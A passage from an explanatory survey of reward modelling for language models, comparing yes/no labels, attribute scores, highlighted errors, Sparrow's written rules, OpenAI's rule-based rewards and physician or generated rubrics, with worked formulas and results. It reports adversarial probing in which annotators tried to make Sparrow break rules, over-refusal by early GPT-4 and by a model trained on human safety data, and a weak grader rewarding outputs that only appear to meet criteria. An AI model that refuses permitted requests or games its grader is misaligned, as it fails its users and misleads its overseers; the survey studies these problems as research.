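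Another possibility is that WebGPT's final verdict already reflected most of what the extra answers could add, because annotators were supposed to give unsupported information the highest priority. This explains the difference less convincingly, since Sparrow's annotators also judged support just before choosing.

The two results may not conflict. Nakano and colleagues report that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%, so even a small gain from extra questions could be worthwhile. They kept about 5,500 comparisons for evaluation. If accuracy was around 70%, the margin of error was a little over one percentage point, and they could easily have missed a smaller improvement. A fair test would train the same reward model on the same comparisons, once with all of the extra answers, once with a tenth of them and once with none.

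### Yes/no answers as the training signal

Some developers have trained on the answers directly instead of using comparisons. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model whose annotators judged one reply at a time. They answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the reply was sensible, then specific, then interesting. Any answer other than "yes" ended the sequence, and the remaining answers were recorded as "no". Five annotators judged each reply, which counted as having a quality if at least three of them answered "yes".

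Each question makes up for a weakness in the one before. Thoppilan and colleagues describe a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scores 70% for sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models of the time, but its replies are almost never specific. Instructions for throwing a ball that begin by telling the user to pick it up are both sensible and specific, but not very interesting.

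The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA itself to predict these labels, along with a label for safety. When a user wrote something, LaMDA generated several candidate replies and predicted the labels for each one. The system discarded candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and sent the user the remaining one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A reply that is certain to be sensible but gets zero on the other two terms scores 3. A reply with a 70% chance of being sensible needs 0.9 from those two terms to match it. Safety isn't part of the sum, so a high score can't make up for falling below the safety threshold.

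Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predictions to select 800,000 turns of conversation from a pool of 2.5 million, and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. They report significant gains in quality and safety over the model before fine-tuning. These gains show that answers to questions can improve a model without any comparisons, but not that they improve it more than comparisons would have.

### Scores on five attributes

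Annotators can give finer answers than "yes" or "no". For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored outputs from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues kept the same five attributes but used outputs from stronger models, recruited about 1,000 annotators and had at least three annotators, rather than one, score each output. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two outputs each.

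The table shows how well annotators agreed on each attribute and how closely the attribute's scores followed the scores for helpfulness. The measure of agreement is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final dataset | Correlation with helpfulness |
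|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Agreement improved partly because the guidelines became clearer and partly because the team filtered the data. The team removed annotators who often disagreed with others, kept the three closest sets of scores when there were up to five, and dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness scores were too far apart. They discarded about half of all annotations. The final figures describe only the data the team kept, so two ordinary annotators would probably agree less.

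The correlations suggest that the five scores contain less information than five independent scores would. For example, an output's correctness score predicts its helpfulness score very well. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because nearly all the outputs were coherent, so their helpfulness depended largely on factual accuracy. Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an output influences every answer about it (see "Systematic errors in each kind of judgement").

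Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all five of the annotators' scores by minimising the squared error. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a predicted 4 is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt, so two bad answers can both get low scores. The researchers also argue that scoring verbosity separately helps the reward model distinguish length from quality.

In June 2024, the largest reward model trained on HelpSteer2 led the main ranking on RewardBench with 92.0% accuracy. RewardBench is a public test in which a reward model must score the better of two outputs higher. A smaller HelpSteer2 model, built on Llama 3 70B, reached 88.8%. The same base model reached 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, a much larger set of comparisons from Anthropic, and only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer data. The original data has the same five attributes, so the attribute scores can't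 explain the whole gain. Better outputs and more careful annotation evidently mattered a great deal.

### Marking the faulty words

A score for correctness still doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators highlight the faulty words and name the type of error. One type was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and another was facts that were wrong or that the supplied passages didn't support. Annotators could also mark the whole answer as incomplete. In the long ibuprofen answer, an annotator would highlight the assurance about food as a factual error and leave the accurate warning about the kidneys unmarked.

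Two annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained a factual error, and on which part of a sentence was irrelevant. The researchers therefore trained three reward models, each working on a different length of text:

- The relevance model judges each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, and gives +1 for no error or −1 for an error.
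- The factuality model does the same for each whole sentence.
- The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The researchers trained it on comparisons, which they derived from the annotators' marks for missing information.

During reinforcement learning, the language model receives each reward as soon as it finishes the relevant stretch of text. Leaving out the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the total is

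0.3 × (sum of relevance rewards) + 0.5 × (sum of factuality rewards) + 0.3 × completeness score

The sentence about food would lower the long answer's reward by 0.5, with the penalty applied at that sentence. An ordinary reward model would give a single score at the end of the answer, and the training algorithm would have to determine which sentence had lowered it.

For comparison, the same group of annotators judged pairs of answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on those choices. They then trained the same small language model, T5-large, with each kind of feedback. Human annotators found fewer errors of both marked types in answers from the version trained on highlighted errors. Its answers were judged more complete than those of the preference-trained version in 19.5% of 200 comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, and the rest were ties.

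The result for overall quality was much closer. The version trained on highlighted errors won 30.5% of the comparisons and lost 24.5% (61 wins to 49). If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The experiment gives good evidence that the model improved on the faults annotators marked, but only weak evidence that people preferred its answers overall.

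The conventional reward model also predicted preferences poorly, choosing the preferred answer in only 57.2% of held-out pairs. The completeness model chose correctly in 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall comparisons of long answers are more ambiguous than judgements of one fault. The conventional model's low accuracy also means that they compared their method with a weak baseline.

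In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of giving rewards sentence by sentence. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using an existing automatic scorer and no new human feedback. Rewards based on a single score for the whole text reduced the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs from 0.192 to 0.130, while rewards based on the change in score after each sentence reduced it to 0.081. Some of the benefit of marking errors may therefore come from locating them, regardless of which questions the annotators answer.

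### Reversing the winner by changing the weights

LaMDA's ranking formula and the fine-grained reward are both cases of a general form:

reward(x, y) = w₁ × a₁(x, y) + w₂ × a₂(x, y) + … + w_K × a_K(x, y)

Here a₁ to a_K are the predicted answers to K questions about output y to prompt x, written as numbers, and w₁ to w_K are their weights. A developer can train on the result as on any other reward.

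Suppose annotators are asked whether evidence supports the claims in each ibuprofen answer, how fully the answer explains its advice, and whether it is easy to follow. A reward model has learned to predict their judgments on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the total reward under two sets of weights, listed in the same order as the questions.

| Answer | Support | Explanation | Ease | Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
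|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Short | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The short answer wins under the first set of weights, and the long one wins under the second. The annotators' judgments and the reward model's predictions are the same in both cases. Ease of reading doesn't affect the result because both answers have the same score for it.

The numbers assigned to responses such as "some" matter as much as the weights. The long answer scores 0.5 for support because the developer decided that "some" lies halfway between "none" and "all". If "some" counts as 0.8 instead, the long answer's total under the first set of weights rises to 0.88 and it wins. A developer who wants to rule out the false assurance can reject any answer with a support score below a threshold of, say, 0.75, as LaMDA's developers did with a threshold for safety.

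Wu and colleagues showed that changing the weights also changes a trained model's behaviour. They varied only the weight for relevance and kept those for factuality and completeness constant. The first two result columns show the share of text segments that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
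| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Lowering the weight of the relevance reward from 0.4 to 0.2 made the answers nearly 50% longer on average. They contained more of the supplied passages, which made them more complete and more accurate but less focused. The scores for these qualities come from the same reward models that the researchers used for training, so they may exaggerate the changes. But when the researchers read 30 examples themselves, 24 followed the pattern. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers.

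### Who sets the weights

The developers set the weights in all these systems, mostly by trial. Thoppilan and colleagues tripled the weight of sensibleness because that worked well for all their measures. Wang and colleagues combined three of their five attributes into one reward:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated the better outputs from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts. The people who decided which RewardBench outputs were better therefore indirectly influenced the weights. Complexity and verbosity have no weight, although annotators scored both for every output. Since helpfulness and correctness almost always rise and fall together in the data, the formula is close to a single score with a weight of 1.45, plus a coherence score with a smaller weight.

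WebGPT's procedure left the weighting to the annotators. Each one combined the judgements about support, relevance and coherence into a final verdict, with only the researchers' rough priorities as a guide. A developer who has both the separate answers and the verdicts could estimate the annotators' implicit weights by putting the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(w₁ × [a₁(A) − a₁(B)] + … + w_K × [a_K(A) − a_K(B)])

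and finding the weights that make the verdicts most probable. This would base the weights on evidence about people's priorities, but it would also reproduce their biases. If annotators prefer long answers for no good reason, the question about explanation will probably get too much weight. The method would also struggle with scores as closely related as HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness, because many different pairs of weights would fit the verdicts almost equally well.

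Developers can avoid weights by setting a target score for each attribute. Wang and colleagues did this with SteerLM, which trains a language model to write outputs with requested scores. Requesting the maximum of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 for complexity and verbosity, gave better outputs than requesting 4 for everything. A weighted sum can't express that preference for a middle value, because a positive weight on verbosity always rewards more of it and a negative weight always rewards less. Someone still has to choose the targets, and a patient who wants a quick answer about ibuprofen may want a different level of detail from a pharmacist.

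## Judging outputs against written rules

DeepMind trained Sparrow partly on whether its replies broke written rules. Glaese and colleagues published the rules, the annotators' task and several tests of whether the rules helped. Later systems use language models to check replies against the rules, and sometimes to write the rules.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

The researchers wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these three broad goals into 23 rules. Sparrow must stay on topic and must not repeat itself unnecessarily. It must not threaten anyone, claim to have a body or feelings, or pretend to take actions in the real world, such as sending an email.

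Sparrow's rules came from several sources. Glaese and colleagues started with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it a long prompt showing good behaviour in a conversation. They based several helpfulness rules on the faults they saw in the prompted model. It seldom produced harmful text unless someone provoked it, so they took the harm rules from research on abusive language and then looked for conversations that broke them. An in-house legal expert helped to word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The researchers did not try to write a complete set, and they say the rules would need a lot of work before real use.

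Each rule is short and makes sense on its own, because annotators dealt with a different rule in each conversation. But people can disagree about how a short rule applies. The medical rule forbids medical advice and any impression of medical authority, but allows general questions about medicine. In the ibuprofen example, the long answer's assurance about food fairly clearly breaks this rule. The short answer is harder to judge because its warning about the kidneys could be general information or advice to a particular patient.

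Even the people who wrote the rules disagreed about such cases. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion among four of them about a conversation in which a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One author thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. A third then noticed that Sparrow had said it was clearly not male, which might break a different rule. The researchers conclude that subtle cases need this kind of discussion, which an annotator working alone can't have.

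### Trying to break one rule at a time

In the main task, called adversarial probing, an annotator saw one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it during a reasonable conversation. The annotator then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded the "unsure" verdicts in the middle and merged the rest into "break" and "follow".

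A classifier needs examples of failure, and probing supplies them faster than ordinary conversations would. Probing produced 14,576 conversations. The share of violations among the verdicts used for training ranged from 8% for the rule on legal advice to 41% for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

The annotators lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They first completed five to ten practice tasks with the correct answers explained. They could skip any rule or conversation without penalty, and the researchers limited how much data they collected on the most unpleasant subjects. These precautions left the data uneven, with 4,302 judgments on the rule about feelings but only 284 on the rule about sexual aggression. Annotators reported that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without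 harmful language in 12 of 533 surveys after probing, and in 13 of 209 surveys after reading and judging other people's conversations.

### A classifier that takes the rule as input

Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier for all the rules, because separate classifiers would have had very little data for some of them. Its input is the conversation followed by a yes/no question about whether Sparrow followed a rule, with the text of the rule included in the question. The classifier is a version of Chinchilla fine-tuned to give the annotators' answer, and its probability for "yes" is the rule score.

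The conversation comes before the rule in the input, so the classifier can process the conversation once and reuse the result for every rule. Checking 23 rules therefore takes much less than 23 times the compute needed to check one. Glaese and colleagues expected that a system with hundreds or thousands of rules would still need a different design.

### Specific rules compared with one general rule

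A developer could avoid this work by using a single general rule against harmful statements. To find out what the specific rules added, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the baseline model. In 538 of them, the annotator tried to break one specific rule. In the other 540, the annotator tried to break the general rule, with the specific harm rules listed as examples. Other annotators then judged the conversations against all the rules, including the general one. Two people judged each rule, and nobody judged more than five rules per conversation, because the researchers thought people could keep only a handful in mind.

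Annotators agreed more about specific rules than about the general harm rule. To compare the two, the researchers merged the specific verdicts into a single verdict on whether the conversation broke any specific harm rule. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the merged verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). The comparison is imperfect because the merged verdict pools judgements from several people, who each saw only some of the rules. An alpha of 0.53 is also not high, though it was 0.44 when Sparrow's annotators chose the best of three replies in a separate evaluation. Agreement varied between rules and was low for subtle ones, such as the rule against microaggressions.

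The specific rules also made better training data. The researchers trained one classifier that took the rule as input and another that predicted only whether a conversation broke any rule. They trained both on 70% of the 538 conversations that targeted specific rules and tested them on the rest. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen rule-breaking conversation a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen compliant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

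| Classifier | AUC, half of the training data | AUC, all of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the rule as input | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Predicts "any rule broken" | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The first classifier did better with half the data than the second did with all of it, but the test contained only about 160 conversations. The first classifier also answered in words, while the second had a new output layer, so some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from the finer labels.

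Annotators were also more likely to get the model to break a rule when they were given that rule to target than when they were looking for harm in general. For example, few people thought to seek financial advice from the model, although it was on their list.

Specific rules miss harms their writers didn't foresee. Glaese and colleagues found new kinds of harm in at least 19 (about 3%) of 566 conversations that probed the general rule. All the new harms involved misinformation or hazardous information. The annotators had a list of known harms in front of them, which may have discouraged them from thinking of others. The researchers suggest using a general rule to discover harms and then writing specific rules for them.

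### Training on preferences and rules together

Sparrow's annotators also chose between replies, after answering the questions about evidence described in "Answering questions about an output". When the researchers trained a version on these preferences alone, annotators chose its replies over the baseline's much more often, but it broke more rules under probing. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced the violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts. Doing both gave the lowest violation rate, and annotators still clearly preferred the result to the baseline. The preferences evidently didn't capture everything in the rules. Many of the people choosing between replies had never seen the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that these people sometimes picked replies that broke them.

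People trying to make the finished Sparrow system break one of the first 18 rules on the list succeeded in 8% of conversations. This rate doesn't show how often Sparrow would break a rule in everyday use.

Sparrow was no better than the baselines on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues propose several causes. Sparrow could find persuasive web pages that offered medical advice or stereotypes, the precautions for annotators had limited the data on some rules, and the preference data may have rewarded violations. A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because there were 1,168 verdicts on medical advice and 1,022 on legal advice, compared with 517 on threats, where Sparrow did improve. For medical advice, search results seem the more likely cause. The rule on stereotypes has a further limitation, because a classifier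 that checks one conversation can't detect a bias that appears only across many (see "Systematic errors in each kind of judgement").

### A broken rule can cost very little

To answer a user, the best-performing version of Sparrow generated eight candidate replies, four with evidence from the web and four without. It sent the one with the highest value of

score = sigmoid(r − r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

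Here r is the preference reward model's score for the reply, r̄ is the average preference score on a validation set, and p₁ to p_n are the rule scores. The first term is 0.5 for a reply with an average preference score and approaches 1 as that score rises. The second term is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

Suppose that a reply scores 0.95 on all 23 rules. The geometric mean is then 0.95. If one rule score falls to 0.10, so that the classifier is fairly sure of a violation, the mean falls only to

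0.95^(22/23) × 0.10^(1/23) ≈ 0.86

A slight advantage in appeal can outweigh an almost certain rule violation. A compliant reply of average appeal has a total score of 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.475. The rule-breaking reply beats it if its preference term exceeds 0.475 / 0.86, or about 0.55. That takes a lead of only 0.21 in preference score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would choose the rule-breaking reply just 55% of the time with that lead.

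The reward during reinforcement learning used the arithmetic mean of the rule scores. In the same example, this mean falls from 0.95 to 0.91, an even smaller drop, although the researchers rescaled the preference and rule rewards before adding them.

Without the root, a single violation would be decisive. Breaking one rule reduces the plain product of the 23 scores from 0.31 to 0.03, so a reply that did so could never beat a compliant reply of average appeal. But the product also magnifies small differences between scores. A reply that scores 0.90 on every rule would have less than a third of the product of one that scores 0.95, even though, according to the classifier, both probably follow each of the 23 rules.

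A developer can also impose a hard limit, as LaMDA's developers did for safety. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents that use software tools, tests its own method against a baseline with such a limit. When a request is sensitive, the baseline multiplies the reward for completing the task by the results of two yes/no checks: whether the agent used a tool, and whether every tool it used was on a safe list, so a single "no" makes the reward zero.

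Hard limits work well only if the verdicts are reliable. If a classifier judges each of 23 rules correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a faultless output will pass all 23 only 31% of the time. Early in training, a model may also fail at least one check on nearly every attempt. The reward is then almost always zero, so reinforcement learning has few successful attempts to learn from. Hard limits therefore suit a few serious rules that are easy to judge, such as one against false assurances about drug safety, while an average is adequate for rules about repetition or tone.

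### GPT-4's multiple-choice rubric

Sparrow's classifier needed thousands of human verdicts. For GPT-4, OpenAI had the language model itself apply the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models", which are GPT-4 classifiers that receive an output, usually with its prompt, and a rubric written by a person. In the published example, the rubric is a multiple-choice question with four options:

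- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an output with disallowed content
- a safe output that doesn't refuse

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests for help with a crime and for not refusing questions known to be harmless. It added this reward to the usual one based on human preferences.

OpenAI blamed vague instructions to annotators for some of the behaviour it wanted to correct. An early version of GPT-4 sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocent requests, such as where to find cheap cigarettes. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the finished model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure reflects all the safety work on GPT-4, a much stronger model, so it doesn't measure how much the rubrics contributed. People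 still wrote the rubrics and decided which kinds of request the model should refuse.

### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later OpenAI method much more fully and compares it directly with human safety data. Each rule ranks combinations of propositions, which are yes/no statements about an output, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user's morals". For a request that the model should refuse outright, the ideal output contains a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A preachy refusal ranks lower, and an output with forbidden content ranks lowest.

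A grader judges each proposition separately, because the researchers found that language models handle narrow questions more accurately than a long policy all at once. The total reward is

R_total = R_preference + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + w_N × φ_N

Here R_preference comes from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Most of the φ terms are the grader's probabilities that the propositions are true, and a few are probabilities for whole categories, such as "ideal". There are 18 to 23 terms, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse outright or decline with sympathy.

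The researchers fitted the weights to examples instead of choosing them by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four outputs of deliberately different quality, which the rules put in order. Each pair in the wrong order, or too close together, adds to the loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

If the better output has a reward of 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero once the better output's reward is higher by at least 1. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Weights set by hand generally made the model refuse too much.

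People had three jobs in this method. The first was to agree on the policy, which Mu and colleagues assume everyone concerned had already done. The second was to turn the policy into propositions and instructions for the grader. For the third, the researchers labelled the propositions in 518 outputs and revised the instructions until the grader's answers matched their labels well.

The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, agreed with these labels 93.6% of the time. Three smaller graders agreed 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% of the time, the last worse than a coin toss. The researchers tuned the instructions on the same labelled set, so even the best figure may be somewhat too high. People and software also disagreed about which rules should apply. When an automatic label said that the model should comply with a request, human labels agreed only 85% of the time.

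For the comparison, annotators who had worked with similar safety instructions for months rated outputs from 1 to 7, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. Members of the research team then judged the finished models' outputs without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The last column shows how Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, judged outputs for 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

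| Training data | Outputs without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | Safe according to Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| Helpfulness and Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

The model trained with rules scored clearly higher on F1 than the other two. But F1 counts a needless refusal and a harmful output as equally bad, which is why the model with no safety data came second. The model trained on human safety data was the safest of the three. It produced unsafe outputs on 1.2% of the real users' unsafe prompts, compared with 4.8% for the model trained with rules. A developer who worries more about harm than about refusals could reasonably prefer the human data.

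The human data also had faults that better instructions might have prevented. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal as an example of a bad output, so the reward model hadn't learned to give refusals low scores. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 and trained again. In another experiment, some annotators favoured replies to suicidal users that gave an American hotline number, which is no use in other countries. The researchers could correct such a mistake in the rules by rewriting a sentence, but correcting it in human data meant collecting or relabelling examples. This is a good reason to use rules when the policy is clear and likely to change, though it doesn't show that carefully collected human data would perform worse.

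Mu and colleagues expect the method to be less suited to subjective tasks, such as judging whether an essay is good. They suggest combining rules for definite requirements, like a ban on slang, with human preferences to judge qualities such as coherence. They also warn that moving judgement from people to a language model reduces human oversight and may amplify the model's biases.

### Point-scored rubrics from physicians

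The same rules on refusals can apply to thousands of prompts. Good medical advice depends more on the particular case, so HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses different criteria for different conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians gave each criterion points according to its importance, and a grader decides which criteria an output meets.

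Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give a general formula for such scores:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_m v_m) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here v is 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of points. A criterion that describes a fault has negative points. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
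|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm the kidneys | 5 | met | met |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor first | 4 | met | met |
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | met | met |
| Explains how the two drugs act | 2 | met | not met |
| Claims that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk | −6 | met | not met |

The positive points add up to 14. The long answer scores (14 − 6) / 14, or 0.57, and the short one scores 12 / 14, or 0.86. If the physician had deducted only one point for the false claim, the long answer would have won with 0.93, because negative points are still averaged with the positive ones. If no physician had thought to include the claim in the rules, the long answer would have had a perfect score.

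Averaging over conversations can also hide failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average, and that they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

### How closely graders and generated rubrics match experts

A grader can replace an expert in checking outputs against criteria or in writing the criteria, and the evidence is better for checking. Besides the 93.6% that Mu and colleagues measured, Tkachenko and colleagues report high agreement between experts and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, when both applied the same rubrics to the same outputs. They showed the grader one output and one criterion at a time, without the user's prompt, and collected three verdicts on each pair. This method works only if every criterion makes sense on its own, as Sparrow's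 rules had to for human annotators.

Writing criteria is harder. Rubricon uses a language model to generate rubrics. It drafts five versions and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's outputs from a weaker model's. It then adds requirements the draft missed, and removes criteria that the weaker model meets noticeably more often than the stronger one does or that an evasive answer would satisfy. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the finished rubrics by ranking eight outputs for the same prompt, once by the generated rubric and once by an expert's.

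The rank correlation between the order given by the generated rubrics and the order given by the experts' rubrics averaged 0.428 over four sets of tasks, and 0.388 on HealthBench. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best rival method averaged 0.393. Even the best generated rubrics ordered the outputs quite differently from the experts' rubrics. Some of the difference is probably noise, because most of the eight outputs came from capable models and may have been similar in quality.

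Expert rubrics also have flaws. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written example answers did not score highly under the physicians' criteria. They also dropped the chemistry tasks from another test because experts had written vague criteria and demanded inconsistent numerical precision. They recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

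### Training on rubric scores

A rubric score can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which extends this training to subjects without a checkable right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that rubrics can also help in mathematics, where checking only the final answer means accepting correct results reached through bad reasoning. It cites one study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

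Physicians can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so researchers mostly generate rubrics with language models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and a reference answer, and has it write criteria in four categories. Essential criteria are those an output must meet to be valid, important ones strongly affect its quality, optional ones concern style or extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. People write only the prompt that defines these categories and, sometimes, the reference answer.

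*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Those for medicine and writing averaged over 30 criteria each. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, proposed criteria. The method then compared two very good outputs and added criteria for what made one exceptional, so that strong models wouldn't all get full marks. During training, a program checked objective requirements such as word counts, and a grader gave yes/no verdicts on the rest. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the output met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

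The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the best-scoring outputs from several models. They then trained it with reinforcement learning separately for each subject. HealthBench and LLMEval-Med are medical tests, while GPQA-Diamond contains hard science questions with fixed answers.

| Model | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
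| Qwen3-14B-Base | 22.8 | 50.3 | 38.8 |
| After fine-tuning only | 44.4 | 67.3 | 45.8 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 79.5 | 58.4 |
| After both | 69.3 | 83.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen's own trained version, without extended reasoning | 46.7 | 70.2 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 85.7 |

The rise on HealthBench from 22.8 to 69.3 is measured against a base model that had not yet learned to answer users' questions properly. Qwen's own version is a fairer comparison, and the gain over that is still 22.6 points. The small model also passed GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, on both medical tests, but it stayed 27 points behind on GPQA-Diamond, which isn't scored with a rubric. The training may have taught it to include what rubrics usually reward, such as warnings, referrals and thorough coverage, more than it added knowledge. That may still make for better medical answers, but the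 scores don't show that the model has become a better source of medical facts than GPT-5.

The choice of grader also affected the result. When Li and colleagues used a grader with 7 billion parameters during reinforcement learning, the trained model scored 60.3 on HealthBench, compared with 66.4 when the grader had 235 billion. A weak grader presumably rewards outputs that only appear to meet a criterion.

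In October 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues reported a more tightly controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with rubrics from the best rival generator, and kept everything else the same. They then scored both models on 500 other prompts using the physicians' criteria. The model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 20.5% higher than it had before training and 4.5% higher than the other model. The gap between the two trained models was 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.04. Two other graders, from different companies, scored the same outputs and also gave the Rubricon-trained model higher scores.

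This is good evidence that the quality of the criteria matters, since nothing else differed between the two models. Physicians supplied the standard for the test, but a grader applied it. The researchers did not train a third model on the physicians' own rubrics, or a fourth on human comparisons, so the experiment can't show how much worse the generated criteria are than either. The section "Experiments that compare the methods or turn one into another" describes studies that evaluate both rubrics and comparisons, and others that derive the rubrics from comparisons.

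## How much information each kind of judgement carries

A list of criteria leaves a fuller record than a choice between two outputs, which is one reason to expect a model to learn more from it. Information theory measures the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the possible results of a judgement have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in learning the result is its entropy:

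H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + …

Entropy is highest when all the results are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of results. The table gives this maximum for several judgements from the earlier sections.

| Judgement | Possible results | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two outputs | 2 | 1 |
| Better of two, or a tie | 3 | 1.6 |
| Best of five | 5 | 2.3 |
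| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 |
| InstructGPT's eleven yes/no labels | 2,048 | 11 |
| Verdicts on Sparrow's 23 rules | 8,388,608 | 23 |

A ranking of K outputs carries at most log₂(K!) bits. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, then A must beat C. Even so, a ranking of nine yields up to 2.1 bits for each output the annotator reads, compared with 0.5 for a single pair.

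### The effect of annotators' mistakes

These ceilings count everything an annotator might record, mistakes included. To find how much a choice reveals about which output is really better, subtract the entropy that comes from errors. The agreement rate gives a rough estimate of those errors. In both InstructGPT and WebGPT, two annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

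p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

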